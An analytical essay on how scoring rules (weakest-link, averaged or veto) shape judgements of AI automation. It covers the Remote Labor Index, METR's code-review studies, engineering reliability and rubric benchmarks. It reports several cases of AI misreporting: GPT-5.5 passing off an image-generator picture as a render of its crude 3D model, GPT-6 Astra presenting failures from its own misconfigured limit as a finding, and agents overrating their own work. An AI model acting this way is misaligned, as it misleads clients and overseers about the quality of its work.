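*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models production in which machines can take over some of the tasks. It keeps Kremer's assumption that task qualities multiply, and adds that a machine does its task at a given quality while a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the remaining tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

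In an invented example, a designer has ten hours for five tasks. Each task takes four hours to do perfectly, and its quality falls in proportion if she spends less. The machines in the table do their tasks perfectly.

| Tasks done by machine | Designer's hours per remaining task | Output as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 3 | 5 | 100% |

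The first machine adds 12 percentage points and the second adds 43. If each machine costs the equivalent of 20 points of output, buying one loses money, but buying three gains 97 points for the price of 60. If the machines start out poor and improve gradually, the designer should buy none until their quality reaches about 0.86, and then buy three at once.

Gans and Goldfarb derive both effects in general form: automating one task changes the return to automating others, and firms may have to adopt machines in bundles even if the machines improve smoothly. They also find that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the machines make the remaining manual tasks more valuable. They conclude that the usual indices of a job's "exposure" to AI overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other this way, because the indices use a linear formula to add up the risk to each task.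 That formula is reasonable, however, for a freelancer who sells logos to some clients and translations to others, because those tasks do add up.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a related idea to whole economies, using the quantity of each task instead of its quality. In its simplest form, their production function is

Y = (Y₁^p + Y₂^p + … + Yₙ^p)^(1/p), with p below zero.

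This is the power mean again, with a sum in place of the average. The exponent is p = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is less than 1, so every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, for example, then p is −1, and ten tasks at 10 units each give an output of 1. Increasing nine of them brings large gains at first, but the gains run out. Doubling the nine raises output to 1.8, multiplying them by 100 raises it to 9.2, and even infinite amounts would raise it only to 10, the quantity of the tenth task.

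Jones and Tonetti, unlike Kremer, let firms move labour and capital into whichever task is scarce, and they treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task. Their simulations still show growth accelerating slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines do the last tasks limiting output.

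Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that those dates are speculative. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". The ceiling on output requires σ to be below 1 but doesn't depend on that measurement.

### One song and a whole catalogue

Creative work often needs several people who can't cover for each other. The economist Richard Caves called this the "motley crew" property in *Creative Industries* (2000). A film needs writers, actors, camera operators and editors, and each must reach some minimum standard before the film has any commercial value. In the terms used here, that is a conjunctive rule, although better work above the minimum still makes a better film.

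Adam Mastroianni argues in Experimental History that novels, like recorded music, are strong-link cases. If regulators let only trained musicians release songs, they would remove a lot of bad music along with most of the great music.

Caves and Mastroianni can both be right because Caves describes how people make one piece, while Mastroianni describes how an audience uses many. Suppose a song needs ten contributions, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The song works only 35% of the time. But if a band records ten such songs, there is a 99% chance that at least one works, and a listener needs only one. Caves says producers release so many pieces because people in the business can't reliably predict what audiences will like, a property called "nobody knows."

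The same alternation occurs within a song. A singer may record a line ten times so the producer can keep the best take, which makes the vocal a strong-link case even though a bad vocal would spoil the song. But the ten songs can also fail together, and recording more won't help if the drummer can't keep time on any of them.

Whether the worst or the best result matters more also depends on the purpose. Experimental History gives the example of a patient choosing a doctor. For a routine procedure, the patient mainly wants to avoid an incompetent one. For a terminal illness, an average doctor is no use, so the patient wants one who might achieve something extraordinary. Similarly, in creative work, a bad result matters less in publishing than in commissions, because a listener can skip a bad song, but a couple who hired someone to film their wedding have only that film.

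### Films, mysteries and flawed classics

It is hard to say where Caves's minimum lies for a particular work. Critics widely panned Sofia Coppola's performance in a major role in *The Godfather Part III* (1990), yet the film received seven Academy Award nominations, including one for best picture. It is more natural to say that the performance lowered the film's value without destroying it, as a q of 0.7 would in Kremer's model, than to say that it was above Caves's minimum. If the film's success is the only evidence that the performance was above the minimum, no film could ever count against Caves's theory.

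A broken clue in a mystery novel looks like a better candidate for a veto criterion, but how much it matters depends on the kind of mystery. If readers are meant to work out who did it, a clue that contradicts the solution ruins the puzzle. In *The Big Sleep* (1939), Raymond Chandler never explained who killed the chauffeur, and he reportedly didn't know when the makers of the film version asked him. The book is a classic anyway, because its readers come mostly for the voice and the atmosphere.

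Some flaws are also easy to separate from the rest of a work. Ernest Hemingway traced all modern American literature to *Huckleberry Finn*, but in the same passage he told readers to stop before the last part, which he considered cheating. Readers can skip that part and lose little, but they can't skip a flaw that runs through every chapter, such as a narrator's unconvincing voice.

However, famous works are a biased sample of flawed works, since the books and films that failed because of a single flaw are mostly forgotten.

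Experiments avoid that problem, but the best-known ones test flaws that don't matter much. Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The Effect of a Pratfall on Increasing Interpersonal Attractiveness*, played students recordings of a candidate for a quiz team who, in some versions, spilled coffee. The accident made an excellent candidate more likeable and a mediocre one less so. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012), in *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, found that a minor drawback could make a product more appealing if people read about it after the product's strengths and weren't paying close attention. So a small flaw can help when the rest is good, which neither a weighted sum nor Kremer's formula would predict. But spilling coffee doesn't affect how well someone answers quiz questions, and the product's drawback was minor, so these results don't show how people react when an essential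 part fails.

AI-written fiction has had trouble with essential parts of a story, such as a consistent plot. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) used an automated check for plot holes and found them more than twice as often in stories generated by language models as in the human-written originals. Those models are now well over a year old, and the study didn't measure how many readers would have minded. The broadest evidence on whether people would accept AI creative work comes from commissions for video, audio and 3D design.

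### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on freelance platforms. One project was to make an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Another was to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan and photographs. The projects span 23 kinds of work and include a good deal of design, architecture, video and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers left out work that involves talking to clients or collaborating in a team.

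Each project comes with the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from, and the freelancer's finished work. An agent gets the brief and the files. Three human judges then independently compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
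2. It satisfies the brief as well, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for the second verdict and is better overall than the professional's.

The majority decides, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy its checklist and still look unprofessional. They therefore asked for one overall judgement, which took 11.4 minutes on average.

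The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. But nearly all the work was bad enough to reject, and two judges who each accepted 3% of it at random would agree 94% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the judges could agree on which work was good. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves. They also rechecked every success, which should have removed some wrongly accepted work.

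Every agent did badly in the first round, in October 2025. The best, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Those projects were cheap, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The agents did best at making sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that judges described in about 400 evaluations.

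| Type of failure | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistent with itself | 14.8% |

Some of the faults were obvious. One video ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one picture to the next.

The shares add up to 113.7%, and each deliverable in the analysis had at least one type of failure, so at most 14% had more than one. A grader who gave equal credit for good quality, completeness, working files and consistency would have scored these deliverables at 72% on average. But the categories are broad, and "poor quality" could mean one clumsy detail or a picture that is bad all over, so the figures don't show that the typical deliverable needed only one small correction to be accepted.

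By July 2026 the best result was more than six times as high, according to scores in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| System | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

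Fable 5's score first appeared as 16.1%, for example in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the judges could evaluate the rest. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%. Its later score of 15.8%, the highest on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, matches 38 successes out of 240, which suggests that the missing projects added three successes to the original 35. With so few successes, sampling error alone makes a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 21% plausible.

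Better models account for only part of the increase. In the first round, agents could spend at most $30 on a project. In the July round, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Each agent in that round had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each agent's work as a demanding client might, and the agent then revised it. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

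Modest improvements in each part of a project can also produce a large increase in acceptance. If every project had ten equally hard, independent components, raising the success rate on each from 69% to 83% would raise the automation rate from 2.5% to 15.8%. Raising it to 95% would bring the automation rate to 60%. Real projects are less uniform, but the arithmetic shows why an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

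The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that take people longer. Under the same simple model, success rates should have fallen if longer projects had more components and each was equally likely to fail. Agents fail at some things that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Whether a project contains something the agent can't do seems to matter more than how many parts it has.

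Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone looked crude up close. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept the ring design or the other two Fable 5 projects it showed as examples.

Even a very high automation rate wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas a profession also includes less clearly specified work. Stronger models have appeared since July, but in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on the group's own tasks, which include graphic design.

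### When checking is cheap

A client who could recognise good work at a glance might not mind a low success rate. The client could order many versions, keep one that works and throw the rest away. This removes Kremer's assumption that quantity can't replace quality. Each version still needs all its essential parts, but the client needs only one good version, so cheap checking turns a weakest-link case into a strong-link one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

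pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If attempts are independent, ten attempts at p = 15.8% would include a success 82% of the time. But if a model always succeeds on 38 of the 240 projects and never on the others, ten attempts at each would still succeed on only 15.8% of the projects.

Mathematics is a clear case of work where people can check the results and keep only the good ones. A proof needs every step, so one wrong sign can invalidate a fifty-page argument. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It therefore produced something worth posting for roughly 9% of them. That success rate would be terrible in accounting, but mathematicians can use the 372 results and ignore the failed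 attempts at the other 3,600 or so problems, which leave those problems as they were.

This works only if someone or something catches the bad proofs. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that can be checked in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they wanted to prove, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof. For the other manuscripts, readers have to find the errors themselves. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error the day after posting them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only errors found within a day.

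A good checker may not be enough when most attempts fail. Suppose 9% of attempts are sound and the checker passes all of them. If it also passes 1% of the faulty attempts, about 91% of the attempts it passes are sound. If it passes 10% of the faulty ones, only about half are sound.

Automated checkers have done worse in creative work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match the human acceptance rate on four earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Even if it had accepted everything the humans did, only 35% of its selections would have been good enough. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer see whether a new model is better than the last. But a client who relied on it to choose finished work would usually get work that wasn't good enough.

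GPT-5.5's bathroom project shows what a weak checker can miss. The picture of the redesigned room looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right software and look at the shapes. Current agents are bad at that kind of work, so the AI judge shared a weakness with the agents it was grading.

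How much selection can help therefore depends on the medium. A listener can hear a whole song in three minutes and reject it sooner. Someone checking whether the clues in a mystery fit together has to read and remember the entire book. The language models that Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov tested became worse at spotting plot holes as the stories got longer.

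## Engineering and software: meeting every requirement

An aircraft has to keep flying when a part breaks, because its passengers can't discard the bad parts the way a client can discard nine of ten logo designs. Engineers have long built reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail, and their methods show when a high average score is enough.

### Series and parallel systems

Parts are in series if the system works only when all of them work. If the parts fail independently, their chances of working multiply, as in Kremer's model. A machine with 100 such parts, each of which works 99% of the time, works only 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Parts are in parallel if one working part is enough. Two independent parts that each work 99% of the time fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01), so the pair works 99.99% of the time.

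The second figure depends heavily on failures being independent. Suppose the road-building firm keeps two pumps in an excavation. Either pump can keep it dry alone, and each fails on 1% of days. If they share a fuel tank, an empty tank stops both, which is called a common-cause failure. If 5% of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both pumps stop for that reason on 0.05% of days. They also stop by coincidence on about 0.009% of days (0.0095²). At least one pump therefore works on about 99.94% of days, and the excavation floods about six times as often as it would with independent pumps.

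| Arrangement of parts that each work 99% of the time | Chance that the system works |
|---|---|
| 100 parts in series | 36.6% |
| 2 in parallel, independent | 99.99% |
| 2 in parallel, 5% of failures shared | 99.94% |
| 3 in parallel, 5% of failures shared | 99.95% |
| 100 independent pairs in series | 99.0% |
| 100 pairs in series, 5% of failures shared within each pair | 94.3% |

The average part is equally good in every row. A third pump on the same tank adds almost nothing, because it only makes coincidental failures rarer. Common causes raised the all-pass rate for the council bids, but they make a backup less useful, because a backup has to work when the main part has failed.

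Duplicating all 100 parts raises the machine's reliability from 36.6% to 99.0% if failures are independent. To get the same result from single parts, the manufacturer would have to make each one fail a hundred times less often.

### The single-failure rule in aviation

Engineers therefore try to design the whole system so that no single failure is catastrophic, and they rarely demand perfect parts. To approve a large aeroplane, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure (certification specifications CS-25, paragraph 25.1309). The equivalent US rule, revised in 2024, sets the same two conditions.

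In its guidance, the agency interprets "extremely improbable" as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. It derives the figure from historical accident rates. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The agency assumes that an aeroplane has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, any one of which is enough to destroy it. It divides the one-in-ten-million rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion.

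No manufacturer could confirm such a low rate by test flights alone. But the single-failure condition doesn't rely on the estimated rate. Even if an engineer calculates that a valve will fail once in ten billion hours, the valve can't be the only thing preventing a crash. The guidance also counts a set of failures as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent, so the firm's two pumps would not satisfy the rule.

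In aviation, a plane must meet every requirement for preventing catastrophes, but the rule for individual parts is much more lenient, so an airline can fly a plane with a broken reading light.

Software and documents need a different kind of backup, because a copy of a faulty clause has the same fault. The usual backup is a check by someone or something other than the writer. A defect then reaches the user only if the writer makes it and every checker misses it. As with layered safeguards around an AI system, this helps most when the checkers miss different things. If automatic tests don't cover a requirement, a human reviewer is the only protection against failing it.

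### Code that passes its tests

Large open-source software projects check proposed changes, called pull requests or patches, in two ways. Automatic tests run the code and compare the results with the expected ones, and a maintainer, who looks after the project, decides whether to merge the patch or ask for changes. Most coding benchmarks use only automatic tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large software projects to an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human developers had completed the tasks in 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the tests those developers had written, and its code passed all of them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none fit to merge as submitted.

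They looked for five types of defect:

| Defect | Four patches that passed the tests | Eleven patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Every patch had at least three of these defects, and the average was 3.8. A grader who gave one mark for each defect-free category, out of five, would therefore have scored the patches at 24%, which is nearly as bad as the all-pass rate of zero. The agent looked better than it was because the tests mostly checked one category, not because scores were averaged.

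The sample was tiny, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR (2026) followed up with a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real tasks from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches that AI systems had written for 95 tasks. The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI, and it asked them to overlook any missing tests.

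Maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. But they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had actually merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests, and roughly half of the test-passing patches still fell short.

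The difference looks larger when METR converts the scores into a time horizon, defined here as how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

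### Current models

Newer models do much better, but many of their test-passing patches still have problems. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* reports two success rates on the same set of tasks from twelve open-source projects. The basic rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass all the behavioural tests. The stricter "tasteful" rate counts only those that also meet task-specific criteria, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution.

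| Model | Passes the tests | Passes every check | Share of test-passing attempts that pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. Claude Opus 4.7 passes the tests more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, but Terra passes all the checks about 1.5 times as often as Opus. Terra is the better choice for a team that intends to merge the code unchanged, though Opus 4.7 might be more useful if the team only wants a working draft to rewrite.

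These results aren't directly comparable with METR's, because the tasks differ and AI models judge code quality. Snorkel AI calibrated the judges against human reviewers and set a low bar, accepting any quality score above 2 out of 5. The stricter rate could therefore be too high or too low.

Models with the same pass rate can also have different abilities. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed every check on 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. At least one of them succeeded on 55 tasks, and all three succeeded on 13. A team that could recognise good solutions might therefore run the three models in parallel and keep the best result.

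But the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their successes had been independent, at least one model would have succeeded on about 69 tasks and all three on only about 4. Some tasks are hard for all of them, which limits how much a second or third model can help.

### Requirements that nobody encoded

A set of tests is an aggregation rule. A patch usually has to pass every test, but requirements without a test get zero weight. Passing all the tests therefore shows only that the code meets the requirements that someone thought of, could express as a test, and wrote down.

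One of METR's 2025 tasks was to write a function that performs some action on every item in a list. Unlike the human developer's version, the agent's skipped empty positions and returned the list at the end instead of returning nothing. The six tests covered neither difference, and the instructions didn't settle which behaviour was right. METR judged the core function correct, but a program that relied on either behaviour could still break.

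Other requirements concern changes that people will make later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for which open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and grading criteria. In one task, a model had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the screen's error output. The user would see the same message either way, but if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go to the file.

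This solution scored zero because the maintainer had made correct use of the function a "blocker", or veto criterion. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These June 2026 scores are from the benchmark's original version, but version 2.0 is now on the public leaderboard, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked a small, non-random sample of patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 tasks. Excessive strictness therefore probably explains little of the difference between test results and maintainers' judgments on that benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier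 coding capabilities* (2026) has since described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training.

Adding tests reduces the number of untested requirements but can't show that none are left. Someone who has never thought of a requirement won't notice that its test is missing. Human reviewers help because they can object to something that nobody listed in advance.

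### Engineering designs in simulation

Physical engineering has long used written requirements. For example, a circuit must amplify a signal by a stated amount, and a bracket must carry a stated load without exceeding a stated weight. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) used such requirements to build EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including robotics, structures and computer chips. Most of the tasks have many acceptable answers, so the researchers run each design through a simulation or another program that measures its performance. Each design gets a score out of 100, with partial credit, and a separate verdict on whether it meets every requirement.

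The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that a design that meets every requirement scores 100.

| Model | Mean score | Designs meeting every requirement | Implied mean score of the other designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 15.7% | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.1 | 22.6% | 24 |
| o1 | 48.5 | 29.2% | 27 |
| o4-mini-high | 49.9 | 34.0% | 24 |
| o3 | 49.0 | 34.4% | 22 |

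For every model in the table, the mean score is between 14 and 21 points higher than the share of acceptable designs. The two measures rank the models almost identically, so someone who only wanted to know which model was best could have used either. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the table doesn't show what AI can design now.

The failed designs scored about 25 out of 100 on average, so most were not near misses, and failures clustered in the same designs. The tasks have between four and five graded items each. If o3 had met each item with a probability of 49%, independently of the others, only about 4% of its designs would have met them all, but 34% did.

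No model produced an acceptable analogue circuit design, although the models' mean scores ranged from 7 to 31. A reader who saw only the score of 31 might expect about three in ten circuits to work. But there were only five circuit tasks, so we can infer little from the zeros about how often the models would succeed on easier circuits.

Guo and colleagues also let some models revise their designs after seeing the scores and simulation results. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3's pass rate rose to almost 60% after ten rounds. An engineer with a good simulator can therefore get far more from a model than its first attempts suggest. But the analogue circuits still failed after ten rounds. Like a set of tests, a simulator covers only the conditions that someone chose to include, so a bracket that would rust through in a year can still pass if nobody modelled rust.

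### Defects that take minutes to fix

An all-or-nothing verdict can make useful work look worthless. A patch that isn't ready to merge may still save most of the work if a maintainer can add the missing documentation in a few minutes. This is a reasonable objection to using METR's result of zero mergeable patches to measure how useful the agent was.

METR estimated how long a person would need to repair each of the 15 patches. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other eleven. Human developers took 78 minutes on average to complete tasks from this set without the agent's patches. Applying that average to every task gives a rough comparison of three ways to work:

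| What the maintainer does | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Writes every change from scratch | 78 minutes |
| Repairs patches that pass the tests and rewrites the rest | 64 minutes |
| Repairs every patch | 42 minutes |

By these estimates, even the patches that failed the tests were worth repairing. Throwing them away would have given up more than half of the possible saving. The objection therefore holds for work that a competent person will check and finish.

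However, the true saving was probably smaller. METR's staff made the estimates by comparing each patch with the human developer's version, so they already knew what a correct solution looked like. A maintainer without that version must first find the defects. The estimates also leave out the time spent instructing the agent. In a separate METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, even though the models of the time scored well on tests.

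METR's 2026 study also suggests that many defects were more than cosmetic. Maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. The human patches averaged about 90%, although the maintainers would have merged only 68% of them, so some were rejected over small things. When METR counted every patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores, adjusted for the human baseline, were still only about half of what the tests indicated. This more lenient standard should have removed most of the gap between AI and human patches if the AI patches had also been rejected over small things.

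Repair time is also a poor guide to the harm a defect can do if nobody finds it. The security company Endor Labs tested GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and found that its code passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks but the security tests on only 34.1%. On at least 48% of the tasks, the code worked but failed the security tests. A developer might fix such a flaw with one line of code, but users won't complain about it because the program appears to work, and an attacker may be the first to notice it.

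## Grading a deliverable all-or-nothing

Evaluators can't test a memo, a budget or a travel plan by running it, as they can with code, so they usually grade such work with a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. The grader may be a person or another AI model, known as a judge. The rule for combining the marks into a grade can then matter as much as the marks themselves.

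### Three ways to score the same marks

Suppose the road-building firm owes the council a monthly progress report, and an AI system writes three drafts. The firm's rubric has seven criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs match the firm's accounts | 5 | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains the delay to the drainage work | 4 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Lists the work finished this month | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
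| Gives no private information about employees | 3 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Has a summary that a councillor can follow | 3 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Captions every photograph | 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| Runs to four pages at most | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |

Draft 1 is a page too long. Draft 2 mentions that a named driver is off work with depression. Draft 3 leaves out the reason for the delay and has a confusing summary.

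A draft's weighted mean is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a draft passes only if it meets every criterion, so the weights make no difference. A third design keeps the mean but treats the worst faults separately. Failing a veto criterion sets the whole score to zero. A penalty, which is milder, subtracts a fixed amount from the weight of the criteria met, and the draft earns no points for avoiding the fault.

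| Rule | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 95% | 85% | 65% |
| All criteria required | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Mean with a veto on private information | 95% | 0% | 65% |
| Mean with a penalty of 5 for private information | 94% | 71% | 59% |

The firm could send Draft 1 after cutting a page, but it must not send Draft 2 as it stands. Only the veto makes that clear, because the all-or-nothing rule gives all three drafts the same verdict and the penalty still ranks Draft 2 above Draft 3. A penalty is a compensatory rule with one large negative weight, so high scores elsewhere can offset it.

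Published benchmarks use both devices. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades long professional projects, such as drafting a set of contracts, by a weighted mean with some negative weights. It also sets "fatal gates", veto criteria that reduce a project's score to zero. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties but no vetoes to grade financial documents. Its largest penalty is 5, while the positive weights in a typical rubric add up to roughly 70 to 85. A fault classed as catastrophic therefore lowers a document's score by only six or seven points out of 100.

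The veto in *DeliverBench* is much stricter, but it applies only within a project. The headline score is an ordinary average over eleven projects, so a system that scored 77 on ten of them and zero on the eleventh would still average 70.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI asks whether it would accept a model's work from one of its own employees. The tasks come from the group's regular work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results by hand. A score of 100% means the group would be happy to automate the task.

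*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models tried 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If a human had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The November round included newer models from both companies. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. By the bound worked out earlier, a model can average 82% without producing any acceptable work if each task has at least six criteria.

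In this case the mean is more informative than the all-pass rate, which is zero for both models. A manager who plans to have someone finish the work would want to know about the 17-point difference in means. Epoch's index of general benchmark results does not show this difference either, because the two models are roughly tied at the top of it.

The verdict also depends on whose standard the graders apply. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as Epoch expects of its employees. If Epoch normally paid contractors for this analysis, it could reasonably count the task as automated.

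A score of 65% doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities.

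This mistake is a good candidate for a veto criterion, even though someone could fix the limit in a moment and rerun the experiment. A reader who saw only the write-up would believe something false, and good charts or clear prose would only make the mistake more convincing.

Fable 5.1 could make a basic chart acceptably on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates the step in its daily work. This matters for interpreting the result that no model did any task acceptably. If evaluators remove tasks once a model can do them, the success rate on the remaining tasks will tend to be zero no matter how many tasks models can do, so a forecaster should count the removed tasks too.

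### Errands in a messy workspace

Epoch's sample is small and comes from one employer. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applied an all-or-nothing rule on a much larger scale. The researchers sorted more than 10 million requests people made to AI assistants into common types, and developers built 100 tasks from them. Each task gives an agent a short request and a workspace that typically holds 188 files, some out of date.

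Twelve models ran the tasks in up to five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes action. With three levels of reasoning effort and three attempts at each, there were 53,100 runs. Code grades ten of the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol grades the other 90 on 5 to 13 criteria each. About half the criteria concern correctness and half safety. For example, an agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but must not reveal it in the reply.

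| Model | Runs that met every criterion | Runs that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% |

Agents met each safety criterion 94% of the time, but 15.7% of runs across all twelve models failed at least one. About one in ten fully correct runs still failed on safety, and a grader who checked only correctness would have accepted them.

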